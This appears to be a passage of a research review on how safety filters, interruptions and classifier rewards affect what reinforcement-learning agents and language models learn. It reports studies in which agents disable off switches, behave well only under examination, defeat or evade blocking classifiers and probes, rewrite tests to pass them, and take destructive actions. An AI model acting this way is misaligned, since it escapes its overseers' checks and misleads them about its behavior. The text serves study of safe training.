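The result depends on where $a'$ comes from. If the algorithm draws it from the learned policy (the virtual policy value), the solution again ignores overrides. If it uses the action the agent actually took next (the empirical policy value), the estimates reflect the reward lost to future overrides. The agent still picks its current action as if it would not be overridden, so it has a state incentive but no policy incentive. The equation for the empirical policy value doesn't always have a solution.

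Langlois and Everitt tested this in a small environment with a flawed reward. An agent chooses to do a task in simulation or in reality, and one time in ten it ends up in the other one. Completing the task honestly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, exploiting the flaw earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality, and aborting earns -3 in either. When the agent reaches the real task, a supervisor simulates its policy. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor forces the real agent to abort.

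Each algorithm reached the same policy in all 100 of its runs. The average rewards below follow from the rules of the environment.

| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Sarsa, virtual | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Sarsa, empirical | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
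| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes honestly | Exploits | 2.7 |

Completing the task honestly everywhere would have earned 1.8. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa did this at first, then switched to a policy that the supervisor kept catching. Empirical Sarsa moved to the place without oversight. The evolution strategy needed far more training, but it found a policy that behaves well under examination and cheats otherwise.

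Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa are the best of these algorithms for safety, despite scoring worst, because when they cheat, the supervisor can see that the reward is flawed. An agent that ignores overrides also makes its faults easy to see.

Ignoring changes to an agent's actions also has a drawback. In another test, an agent can cross a square with a bottle of whisky, which earns it a small reward but makes many of its later moves random. Agents trained with Q-learning and virtual Sarsa drank the whisky because these algorithms ignored this change too. Agents trained with empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoided it, but they disabled the off switch in a test that had one. In these tests, each algorithm either accounted for changes to the agent's actions or didn't, regardless of what caused them. A designer can sometimes get around this by recording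 the wanted interventions as overrides and treating damage as part of the environment.

### Interruptions that the agent doesn't learn from

The result for Q-learning extends an earlier one. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) explains that people may need to stop a robot while it is still learning, and that these interruptions can distort what it learns. For example, a robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone shuts the robot down and carries it inside. The outdoor job then yields about 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, which nobody intended.

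Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if it ends up acting as though no one will ever interrupt it again. They prove that Q-learning has this property but ordinary Sarsa doesn't. Sarsa gains it if it draws the next action from its own policy instead of using the one the interruption forced. Langlois and Everitt's virtual Sarsa uses the same idea.

The proofs require the agent to keep carrying out every action in every state, however rarely. Orseau and Armstrong therefore keep the chance of an interruption below 1 during training and let it approach 1 only in the limit. A filter that never fails violates this condition. The blocked action never happens, so Q-learning's estimate of its value stays at the number the developer initially set. Depending on that number, the agent may keep attempting the action or never try it.

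### Does the theory carry over to language models?

Developers usually train language models with policy gradients, the method behind the three-answer example, rather than Q-learning or Sarsa. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) describes REINFORCE, an early policy-gradient algorithm, as one of the simplest and most widely used. Orseau and Armstrong say it is unclear whether methods in this family can easily be made safely interruptible.

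Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE once, on a toy problem where the override favored actions the policy made unlikely. It earned −0.54 on average, compared with −0.46 for Q-learning and +0.55 for the evolution strategy. They note that REINFORCE behaves differently from all the other algorithms and leave the explanation to future work. So applying their theory to language models is an inference.

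The inference is fairly safe for a filter that reads only text, if the developer credits the model's original output with the reward that follows. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) treats such a filter as part of the environment. If $\phi(s,a)$ is the action that comes out of the filter, the reward for attempting $a$ is $r(s,\phi(s,a))$. This is an ordinary learning problem with an altered reward, which a policy gradient optimizes. The model then has an incentive to write whatever passes, as under reward maximization. In a task with several steps, it also has an incentive to avoid situations where the filter intervenes, because early actions are also credited with the final reward. Langlois and Everitt cite an experiment in which an agent trained on Atari games learned to defeat the classifier that blocked its actions.

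But a policy gradient doesn't find everything that an evolution strategy finds. In the simulation test, behaving well in simulation increases reward only in other episodes, when the supervisor checks the policy before letting the agent act for real. A policy gradient credits actions only with rewards from their own episode, where exploiting the flaw earns 1 and behaving well earns 0. If the agent had separate parameters for each state, it would learn to exploit the flaw in simulation. It would then learn to choose simulation, as empirical Sarsa did, because the supervisor blocked it in reality. A language model uses the same weights in every situation, so what it learns in one can affect its behavior in others.

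The sizes in the three-answer table depend more on the algorithm than the signs do. If the algorithm also rescales advantages by the spread of the group, the push on the harmful answer is −0.30 with replacement and −0.41 with the penalty, so the penalty's push is 1.4 times as strong as replacement's instead of 2.4 times. Making the penalty ten times larger strengthens its push only to −0.46.

A probe is a harder case, because the reward for a text $y$ then also depends on the weights $\theta$. If that reward is $R(y,\theta)$, the full gradient of the average reward is

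$$\mathbb{E}\left[R(y,\theta)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta R(y,\theta)\right]$$

The first term makes well-rewarded texts more likely, and the second changes the activations so that the same text gets a better score from the probe. An ordinary policy gradient computes only the first term, so in theory nothing directly trains the model to evade the probe.

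Wong and colleagues nevertheless found that ordinary penalties shifted a model's activations until its hacks scored lower on the probe. One possible explanation is that a penalty favors answers that happen to get low probe scores, and the weight changes that make those answers more likely also make the activations behind the low scores more common. Screening gives no extra reward for a lower score once an answer has passed, so it should cause less of this. They found no such shift when they screened answers with a probe.

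## Is an agent trained behind a filter safe once the filter is removed?

An agent trained behind a filter is usually not safe once the filter is removed, unless training also penalizes the actions that the filter blocks. Even then, some unsafe behavior tends to remain. Researchers in games and robotics have tested this directly by switching the filter off and counting crashes.

### A human overseer and the Blocker

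Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, wanted agents to learn Atari games without causing any catastrophes, even at the start of training. Atari games have no real catastrophes, so they chose an outcome to forbid in each one. In Pong, the agent must not move its paddle near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it must not shoot its own defensive barriers. In Road Runner, it must not die on the first level.

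For the first 4.5 hours, a human watched every frame of a slowed-down game. When the agent chose a catastrophic action, the human replaced it with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty instead of the usual reward. The researchers then trained a classifier, the Blocker, to imitate the human's decisions. They set its threshold to miss as few catastrophes as possible, accepting more false alarms. The Blocker took over for the next 12 to 24 hours, with the game at full speed.

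Agents trained with oversight caused no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders, while agents with no oversight caused more than ten thousand in each game. The overseen agents also learned to play well. But the Pong agent never entirely stopped attempting catastrophic actions. Saunders and colleagues counted about one blocked attempt per 100,000 frames, or one in every hundred episodes, and each would have been a catastrophe without the Blocker.

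They considered two explanations. The agent chose its actions at random according to learned probabilities, so it could occasionally have been picking a very unlikely action. Or continued training could have been erasing what it had learned. To test these explanations, they switched off the randomness and the learning separately. The table gives attempted catastrophes per episode.

| How the agent picks actions | Learning on | Learning off |
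|---|---|---|
| At random, by learned probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the likeliest action | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing the randomness while the agent was still learning didn't reduce its attempts at catastrophic actions. Turning off learning alone cut the rate of attempts by three quarters, and turning off both stopped them. Saunders and colleagues concluded that the main cause was forgetting. An agent that avoids catastrophes stops receiving penalties for them, and later updates to the same network can weaken the avoidance until the agent tries one again. Even after the agent had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept fluctuating between one in a billion and three in ten.

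A saved copy of this agent could therefore be more or less safe without the Blocker depending on when the developer saved it. If the developer keeps training the model, the rate with learning on is the better guide to its safety; otherwise, the rate with learning off is.

The study also included an agent that lost its filter partway through. At first the human blocked its catastrophic actions, and afterwards it only received penalties for them. In Pong and Road Runner, each penalty was larger than the most reward the agent could get in an episode, so causing a catastrophe was never worthwhile. The agent learned to avoid most catastrophes, but in all three games the rate at which it caused them did not appear to be falling to zero.

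### The death that the Blocker missed

Road Runner was harder because there were more ways to die and dying could raise the agent's score. An agent that dies at the right moment repeats part of the first level, and until it has mastered the second level, it can score more on the first. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual form of this trick, and deaths were rare for most of the training run.

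After 16 million frames, the agent found another way to gain points by dying. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote. That position looks unlike the rest of the game, which is presumably why the Blocker didn't detect the danger. The death rate rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. The Blocker also controlled when the penalty was applied, so when it missed a death, the agent gained the extra points without a penalty.

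The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labeled frames they had used to train the Blocker, then trained it again. This quick repair cut deaths from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, compared with 0.005 with no oversight. Less reassuringly, anyone who had tested the faulty Blocker for 10 million frames would have approved it.

A filter of this kind also becomes harder to train as the agent improves. Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time needed as

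$$C = t \times \rho \times N$$

where $t$ is the time to label one observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations per catastrophic one, and $N$ is the number of catastrophic examples the classifier needs. In Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which comes to about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples from that agent would have taken 110 days.

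### What a policy learns when the filter corrects it

In robotics, a filter usually changes an unsafe action as little as possible. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) limits the speed at which a robot may approach an obstacle to $\alpha h$, where $h$ is the distance to the obstacle and the designer chooses $\alpha$. With $\alpha$ at 1 per second, a robot one meter from a wall may approach it at up to 1 meter per second. If the policy outputs a speed of 3 meters per second, the filter reduces it to 1, but it leaves a speed of 0.5 unchanged.

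Oh and colleagues proved in 2025 that training with such a filter need not reduce performance. They treat the filter $\phi$ as part of the environment, so the reward and the next state depend on the corrected action $\phi(s,a)$.

The proof requires a perfect filter, which blocks every action that could take the agent to a state from which failure may become unavoidable and allows all others. Training must also start from states where the agent can still stay safe. Under these conditions, a policy that is optimal in the filtered environment earns as much reward as the best safe policy, as long as the developer deploys it with the same filter.

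Any policy becomes safe when its actions pass through the filter, so no policy can earn more in the filtered environment than the best safe policy earns outside it. The filter leaves the best safe policy's actions unchanged, so that policy earns the same reward in both environments. The maximum reward in the filtered environment therefore equals the maximum that a safe policy can earn without the filter.

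But this doesn't make the policy safe by itself. In the filtered environment, proposing 3 meters per second has exactly the same consequences as proposing 1. In general, the value of proposing an action is the value of the action the filter puts in its place:

$$Q_\phi(s,a) = Q_\phi(s,\phi(s,a))$$

Training optimizes the policy together with its filter. Many different policies perform equally well with the filter in place, including some that crash as soon as it is removed. For example, a policy that always proposes the safe speed and one that always drives at the wall can both be optimal, and the reward does not favor the first.

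### Switching the filter off

Yang and colleagues tested this directly in a simple simulation where an agent had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. They trained one agent with the filter, one with a penalty for proposing unsafe actions, one with both, and one with neither. They then tested the agents in 1,000 random layouts, running the two trained with the filter both with and without it.

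Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, did something similar with a two-player version of Snake. Their filter, which they call a shield, calculates the risk of a collision over the next several moves and blocks moves that are too risky. Some agents also lost 100 points for each blocked move, the same penalty as for losing the game.

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, warn that an agent may grow dependent on its filter and perform badly without it. The remedy they examine is to subtract a penalty proportional to the squared size of each correction:

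$$r - \alpha\,\lVert a_{\text{proposed}} - a_{\text{corrected}} \rVert^2$$

They tested it on a simulated drone that had to fly a figure-eight. (This $\alpha$ is the weight of the penalty, not the speed limit of the earlier example.)

| Test | Training | Filter on | Filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, success rate | Neither | – | 51.4% |
| Navigation, success rate | Filter | 98.8% | 38.7% |
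| Navigation, success rate | Penalty | – | 91.9% |
| Navigation, success rate | Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Snake, wins in 1,000 games | Neither | 913 | 870 |
| Snake, wins in 1,000 games | Filter | 906 | 698 |
| Snake, wins in 1,000 games | Filter and penalty | 919 | 776 |
| Drone, return (maximum 250) | Neither | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Drone, return (maximum 250) | Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
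| Drone, return (maximum 250) | Filter, penalty weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |

In navigation and Snake, the agents trained with only a filter did worse once it was removed than agents that had never had one. The likely reason is that an unfiltered agent crashes during training, loses reward and learns to steer away, while a filtered agent is kept from crashing and so doesn't learn this. Könighofer and colleagues point out that a blocked action can even look like a safe alternative to the agent, since that action has never led to anything bad.

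Most of the benefit in the navigation test came from the penalty. With the filter off, agents trained with both the filter and the penalty succeeded 92.7% of the time, compared with 91.9% for agents trained with the penalty alone, a difference that could easily be chance. The filter may have helped more when the researchers added noise to the agent's movements, where the success rates were 91.7% with both and 87.6% with the penalty alone. Yang and colleagues also trained a humanoid robot with both the filter and the penalty, then ran it without a filter. It avoided obstacles even when its commands directed it into them, and it climbed real stairs.

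In Snake, the penalty recovered less than half of the lost wins, possibly because the agent tries each dangerous move for only one step before the shield returns it to a safe path. It learns that the move is bad but gets little practice with the situations that follow. Without the shield, one mistake can put it in a position it has never seen. Könighofer and colleagues concluded that an agent trained with a shield still needs it afterwards.

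The drone results show how easily a developer could miss a controller's dependence on the filter. With the filter on, a penalty weight of 1 gave the best return, but only 1.6% above the return with a weight of 10. Someone who tuned the weight on the complete system would choose 1 and get a controller that performs very badly when the filter fails. With a weight of 10, the average return was the same with the filter on or off, but it varied more than three times as much with the filter off, so some of those flights went badly.

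An agent can also earn a good return without being safe. The drone's permitted area was slightly smaller than the figure-eight path, so the drone had to leave the area to follow the path exactly. All the controllers broke the limits when the researchers removed the filter, although those with larger penalties did so less often.

### Making a rescue worth less

If the policy itself needs to propose safe actions, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests adding information from the filter, such as the size of its corrections, to the training objective.

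Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, go further and prove that their agent stays safe without the filter. When the agent proposes an action that is too risky, a backup policy takes over and brings it to safety, but the learning algorithm receives a record in which the episode ended at that moment with a reward of −1. Ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1, so triggering the backup policy is always worse than continuing safely. In Oh and colleagues' filtered environment, the agent instead keeps collecting reward after a correction.

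The guarantee is that the learned policy $\hat\pi$, running alone, is almost as safe as the backup policy $\mu$:

$$\bar V^{\hat\pi} \le \bar V^{\mu} + \varepsilon$$

Here $\bar V$ is the probability of reaching an unsafe state, with earlier failures counting for more, and $\varepsilon$ measures how far the learned policy falls short of the best possible policy in training. The rule that decides when to intervene must also meet certain technical conditions. The method can reduce performance if the rule is too cautious. If the best safe policy would trigger an intervention with probability 1%, the learned policy can lose up to 2% of the maximum possible return, plus $\varepsilon$.

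Designers have tried other ways to make the policy less dependent on the filter. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) proposes applying the shield with a probability that falls over time. The agent then starts to experience the consequences of its unsafe actions, so this method suits cases where a few mistakes are tolerable. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) instead uses the filter's corrected actions as training targets, which directly trains the policy to propose actions closer to them. In the wall example, the policy would learn to propose 1 meter per second, the speed the filter returned.

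### Policies that cooperate with the filter

A designer who intends to keep the filter may want a policy that works well with it. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained four-legged robots for a game in which each tries to reach the other's end of a field. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. They first trained a filter to keep the robot safe against a hostile opponent, then trained the playing policy with that filter in place.

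In simulation, these policies won 76.5% of their games and avoided safety violations in 90.0%. Wu and colleagues also added the filter at deployment to policies that had trained without it. This raised their safety rates by up to 22.4 percentage points, bringing two of the four kinds close to the policies trained with the filter. But their win rates changed by at most 7.4 points and stayed far below 76.5%. They kept proposing unsafe actions, and the filter kept interrupting them. In a version of the game where one robot attacked and the other defended, adding the filter reduced the win rate of the best policy trained without it from 68.1% to 46.0% and made that policy no safer.

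Wu and colleagues write that their own policies had learned to "cooperate with the filter" by choosing tactics that avoided unnecessary overrides. The reward included no term for this, but a badly timed override can make a robot lose the game, which was enough incentive. An override can also help, for example by braking or steadying the robot when it gets too close to danger, and then training doesn't push the policy to learn to do this itself. The comparison didn't include the new policies without their filter, so the 90.0% is a result for the policies and filter together.

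The proof for this work also assumes perfect filters, and Wu and colleagues leave imperfect ones as an open question. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot through a learned filter, with a reward for the task alone. In one walking test, the robot stayed safe 99.95% of the time while keeping 97% of the return it earned unfiltered. They prove optimality for a perfect filter but state that the proof doesn't guarantee anything about the controller they deployed. They also keep old examples of unsafe actions in the filter's training data, partly so that the filter doesn't forget them as the policy becomes safer.

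### How much of this applies to language models?

Most filters on language models act only at deployment and leave the model unchanged, so the closest comparison is with the robots that received a filter only after training. A model may come to depend on a filter if a developer trains it behind one, for example if a coding agent has some of its commands blocked while it learns.

What the agent learns in that case depends largely on what happens after a block. If it gets an error message, tries something else and still earns full reward, it has little reason to stop proposing forbidden commands, like the navigation agent with only a filter. If the block ends the task with a low reward, the setup is closer to that of Wagener and colleagues. Language filters may discourage attempts more than robot filters do, because they often can't replace a harmful output with a similar safe one that earns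 nearly as much reward.

The optimality proof applies less well to language models because no language classifier is a perfect filter. If the filter has gaps, the policy that earns the most reward in the filtered environment may exploit them. Road Runner is the closest match to a language model's situation because the Blocker was a classifier trained on human labels and the agent could gain by getting past it. Experiments on penalizing flagged outputs test whether language models also learn to get past a classifier.

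Another difference is that the Atari agents began with no skills, so everything they learned about catastrophes came from training under oversight. A language model has already learned from a huge amount of text, and often from safety training, before anyone puts it behind a filter. It may keep good habits that it didn't learn from the filter. The Pong result suggests that such habits could fade if later training never requires them, but that is a lot to infer from a small network playing one game.

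Developers can still count blocked attempts throughout training, as Saunders and colleagues did. That count was reliable in Pong because the Blocker caught every catastrophe. With a language classifier, a falling count could also mean that the model is evading the classifier.

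## If flagged outputs are discarded from the training data, does the behavior disappear?

Discarding flagged outputs usually makes a behavior rarer, but some of it can persist no matter how much more filtering is done. In some experiments, models picked up a bad trait from data that contained no bad examples.

A developer samples outputs from a model, discards the ones the filter flags, and trains on the rest. As with screening during reinforcement learning, the discarded outputs become rarer only because training makes the remaining ones more likely.

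### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose 10% of a model's outputs are harmful, and the filter misses 20% of those and passes 95% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 outputs, the filter keeps 20 of the 100 harmful ones and 855 of the 900 safe ones. The harmful share of the training data is then 20/875, or about 2.3%. If the retrained model produces harmful outputs as often as they appear in that data, about 2.3% of its outputs will be harmful, down from 10%.

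In general, each round multiplies the odds of a harmful output (harmful divided by safe) by

$$\frac{1-r}{1-f}$$

where $r$ is the filter's recall and $f$ its false positive rate. Here the factor is 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21. If the filter's misses are random, the second round applies the same factor again and harm falls to about 0.5%.

Suppose the fifth of harmful outputs that the filter misses are all of one kind, say harmful instructions written as fiction, and the filter always passes that kind. The first round still ends with a harmful share of 2.3%, but all the remaining harmful outputs are fiction. The second round catches none of them and wrongly drops 5% of the safe outputs, so the harmful share rises to 2.4%.

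The table compares four filters, all of which pass 95% of safe outputs. The entries are the harmful share after each round.

| Round | Misses 20% at random | Misses one kind (20%) | Misses 40% at random | Misses one kind (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 2.29% | 2.29% | 4.47% | 0.58% |
| 2 | 0.49% | 2.40% | 1.93% | 0.61% |
| 3 | 0.10% | 2.53% | 0.82% | 0.64% |
| 4 | 0.02% | 2.66% | 0.35% | 0.68% |

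After one round, a filter that misses 5% of harmful outputs, all of the same kind, leaves less harm than one that misses 40% at random. By the fourth round it has left more, so a developer who planned four rounds and chose the filter with higher recall would have chosen the worse one.

Wong and colleagues found a similar pattern in their coding environment, although they penalized flagged outputs instead of discarding them. They built artificial monitors by randomly flipping some of the correct labels. At 70% and 90% accuracy, these monitors matched or beat real probes and language-model judges that had scored as well or better before training. Unlike the artificial monitors' random errors, the real monitors' errors followed patterns that the model could learn.

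*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) shows that a model repeatedly retrained on curated samples of its own output converges on the outputs the curator rewards most, until they no longer vary in reward. In the fiction example, the filter passes harmful fiction every time and safe outputs 95% of the time. With enough rounds, the model would write only harmful fiction, but after ten rounds the share would still be 3.6%.

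One defense is to retrain the filter each round. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) analyzes a filter that the developer retrains against the latest model to separate real data from synthetic data. The developer already knows which samples the model wrote, so no one has to label them. But to retrain a filter for harm, someone first has to find the harmful fiction without relying on the filter.

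### A small remainder can grow back

Many developers filter synthetic training data by outcome, keeping every attempt that passes an automatic test. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied what this filter fails to remove. In their task, a model must combine a set of numbers to reach a target. It receives one file that states the problem and another that tests the answer, and it can cheat by changing either.

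The researchers collected about 16,000 attempts from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, or fewer than 200, were hacks. A successful hack passes the test by definition, so this filter could not remove it.

After fine-tuning on this data, the models almost never hacked, so a developer who measured them then might have concluded that 1.2% was harmless. Khalifa and colleagues then trained them by reinforcement learning, with the same flawed test as the main source of reward. During this training, the hacking rates of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B peaked at 80% to 90%. Neither model had learned to hack from reinforcement learning without the fine-tuning.

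However, Llama 3.1 8B's hacking rate stayed near zero throughout, and the rates of two smaller models stayed under 20%. To test whether those smaller models had seen too few hacks, the researchers kept the dataset at 2,000 examples and varied the share of hacks. With 5% hacks, Llama 3.2 3B eventually hacked about 80% of the time, and it reached that rate sooner with 10% or 20%.

The fine-tuning data may also have taught the model a particular way to cheat. The 7B Qwen model, which was fine-tuned on o4-mini's hacks, nearly always rewrote the test. A 3B Qwen model that learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone changed the target number instead. The two models also differ in size, so the data may not be the only reason they cheated differently.

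### When every surviving example looks clean

So far, some bad examples have always slipped past the filter. Even if a filter caught them all, a model can still acquire a trait from text that doesn't mention or display it. Cloud, Le and colleagues called this subliminal learning in their 2025 paper of that name.

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) summarizes the original experiment. Researchers instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any output that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The student then named the owl as its favorite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Broad misalignment also passed through number sequences, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations.

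The effect depends heavily on the teacher and student starting from the same base model. For example, the preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. When a developer uses one version of a model to write training data for the next, the two versions will often share a base model.

Gisler and colleagues tested ordinary prose by having a teacher model, GPT-4.1 nano, paraphrase sentences faithfully while under an instruction to love a particular animal. A second model scored each paraphrase, and the researchers dropped any that strayed from the original meaning. Compared with a student trained on a neutral teacher's paraphrases, the student's preference for the teacher's animal rose by 19.1 points for dolphins and 11.1 for eagles, but by less than 4 for elephants, wolves and owls. When the teacher paraphrased sentences that insulted dolphins, the student's preference for dolphins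 still rose by 18.1 points.

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) transferred a tendency to cheat, which matters more than a favorite animal. They altered a teacher's activations so that it hacked a chess game it could not win honestly, then had it write number sequences. Students trained on the numbers tried to hack in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of unaltered or randomly altered teachers. These students learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 likeliest next tokens, which carry far more information than the text. In another experiment, where the skill was predicting a small neural network's outputs, students learned it from the probabilities but not from the text. A pipeline that stores only filtered text may therefore pass on less of the teacher's behavior.

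### Agents trained on filtered records

Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, used a setup closer to how developers build agents. They fine-tuned a Llama model to delete things, then had it write 400 plans for safe tasks, such as producing a report. They discarded every plan that contained a word like "delete" or "purge" or named a destructive tool, and trained a fresh copy of the model on the rest.

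On ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with an account that had broken the rules, the student's first real action was destructive 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the untrained model. A control student, whose teacher had learned reversible actions in the same format, reached 6.9%, so some of the increase apparently came from both students learning to act at once without investigating. When the agents could investigate first and their actions took effect, 33.9% of the student's episodes ended with something destroyed, compared with 11.2% for the control and 6.4% for the untrained model.

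The size of the effect is very uncertain, since three training runs gave 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8% on the first test. The students also mostly obeyed explicit instructions not to destroy anything.

Dang and colleagues tried a stricter filter, in which another language model audited the surviving plans for any hint of destruction. The audit removed one plan in 1,200, and the student's average rate did not fall.

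The researchers suggest that the filtering itself might transmit the bias. The filter removed between 39% and 84% of the biased teacher's plans but almost none of the controls' plans, and some tasks disappeared from the data. Which tasks remained could then reveal something about the teacher, even though each remaining plan was harmless. This can't be the whole explanation, because with larger models the filter kept most of the data and the students still acquired the bias, and the researchers could not say what transmitted it.

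A developer might cut out only the bad steps instead of discarding whole records. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (Dixit, 2026) tested this with records of agents that sometimes shut down other agents' processes or used resources without permission. The figures below show how often a Llama model fine-tuned on each kind of record leaked confidential information in a later test.

| Training data | Leaked information |
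|---|---|
| None | 4.6% |
| Public tool-use examples | 7.3% |
| Records written as harmless from the start | 15.5% |
| Harmful records with the bad steps removed | 24.6% |
| Harmful records, unfiltered | 24.9% |

Removing the bad steps made almost no difference. But training on records that were harmless from the start also produced more than half of the increase, so training on this kind of synthetic data accounts for much of it. Gemini wrote the records and Llama was trained on them, so the cause is unlikely to be a signal that requires a shared base model. The order of the remaining steps may have carried traces of the behavior, since an agent looking for a process to shut down works differently from one that isn't. Dixit ran the leak test on a single scenario, and the same models showed no scheming in other tests.

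Researchers disagree about how far these findings apply to full-scale training. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that the effect comes from LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights fixed. None of these experiments can rule that out, because Dubiński, Dang, Dixit and their colleagues all used LoRA, and Gisler and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose method OpenAI does not disclose.

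A judge may also pass on its own traits. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), some students acquired a judge's preference from only the scores it gave to unrelated text. The effect appeared in only some combinations of student, judge and trait, and the researchers did not detect it when the judge was built on a different model from the student.

### Honest answers, suspect reasoning

In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) increased a model's reward hacking by training it on data that contained no hacks. Each coding problem had several test cases, one of which was wrong. A program could pass the wrong test only by treating that input as a special case, which counted as a hack.

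The researchers first told GPT-4o-mini to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing, and it hacked 28% of the time. They sampled ten answers per problem, selected honest ones, and checked the resulting 146 examples partly by hand, finding two or three hacks that the automatic judge had missed. They then fine-tuned the model on these answers without the instruction that had encouraged hacking. On new problems of the same kind, the model hacked more than it had before training.

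Hacking fell when the instruction was kept in the training prompts, as the selection arithmetic predicts. The filter was the same with or without the instruction. The result depended on whether the answers were generated under the same conditions in which the model later learned them.

The behavior probably persisted because of the reasoning before each answer, which the filter did not judge. The model mentioned the test cases in half of these passages, said it intended to pass them in 32%, and noticed that one was wrong in 20%. In one passage, it considered a workaround for the faulty tests but then wrote the correct function. Training on this reasoning without the instruction in the prompt taught the model to bring up such thoughts unasked. Nobody tested this explanation by training on the answers alone, so it is likely but unconfirmed.

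The same data raised hacking in GPT-4o but lowered it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked a lot. For a model that often hacks, training on honest answers is still an improvement, even when the reasoning attached to them is suspect. In every model, though, dropping the instruction led to more hacking than keeping it. Azarbal and colleagues think this effect is almost certainly not why today's leading models hack. But they worry that any training that increases a model's reasoning about hacking could also make it hack more, however accurate the labels.

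The result also suggests a remedy that swaps the prompts the other way, by generating answers under an instruction not to hack and then training on them as if the prompt had allowed hacking. Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues developed this idea later in 2025 and called it recontextualization.

A related method keeps the bad examples in the training data and changes only the prompt. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes fine-tuning a small Qwen model only on reward hacks, with an instruction to hack added to each training prompt. When tested without the instruction, the model hacked less than one trained on the same data with ordinary prompts. With two of the four instructions tried, it did better than before training. Instructions unrelated to hacking worked much worse. Plausibly, the instruction already accounts for the hack, so training does less to make the model hack in general.

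According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), Anthropic's risk reports describe using the technique to train Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. The paper notes that the technique only partially protects against reward hacking in reinforcement learning. It also cites a finding that sentences similar in form to the training instruction can trigger misbehavior later, even when they mean the opposite.

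### Feedback that blocked outputs never receive

A filter that acts only at deployment can also reduce future training data. Many developers learn from users' ratings and complaints, but users can't rate or complain about answers they never see. Suppose a model writes 1,000 harmful answers in a given period and users report one in twenty of those they see. The developer receives about 50 reports without a filter, but only two or three with a filter that has 95% recall, because users then see only 50 of the harmful answers.

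No published work appears to measure how much this loss changes a model. The change may be small, because the few remaining reports concern the outputs that the filter misses, which are the most useful ones to know about. The developer can also still look through the blocked answers and have people or a language model label them.

However, a language model may be a poor substitute for users. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compared answers written with and without a user's feedback, and its model judge tended to prefer those written without it.

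False positives distort the feedback in another way. A user whose harmless question triggers the filter sees a refusal and may well complain. If the developer's records don't separate the filter's refusals from the model's own, training on those complaints could make the model refuse less, including on requests it should refuse.

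## What does a model learn when a safety classifier supplies part of its reward?

A model that gets part of its reward from a safety classifier usually becomes less harmful, even when no filter screens its outputs. But the classifier's mistakes also shape what the model learns, so its remaining harmful outputs tend to be the kinds the classifier misses. A capable model may also learn to do whatever it predicts its grader will reward, even when its developers want something else.

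### From written rules to a reward

OpenAI began using automatic verdicts partly because human safety ratings were slow to collect and hard to steer. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) describe raters who favored answers about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help users elsewhere. After a first training run on human ratings, the model refused every test request it should have answered, because the data contained too few low-rated refusals of safe requests.

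Their alternative breaks a safety policy into short statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "uses judgmental language". A language model estimates the probability $\phi_i$ that each statement is true, and the total reward is

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i \phi_i$$

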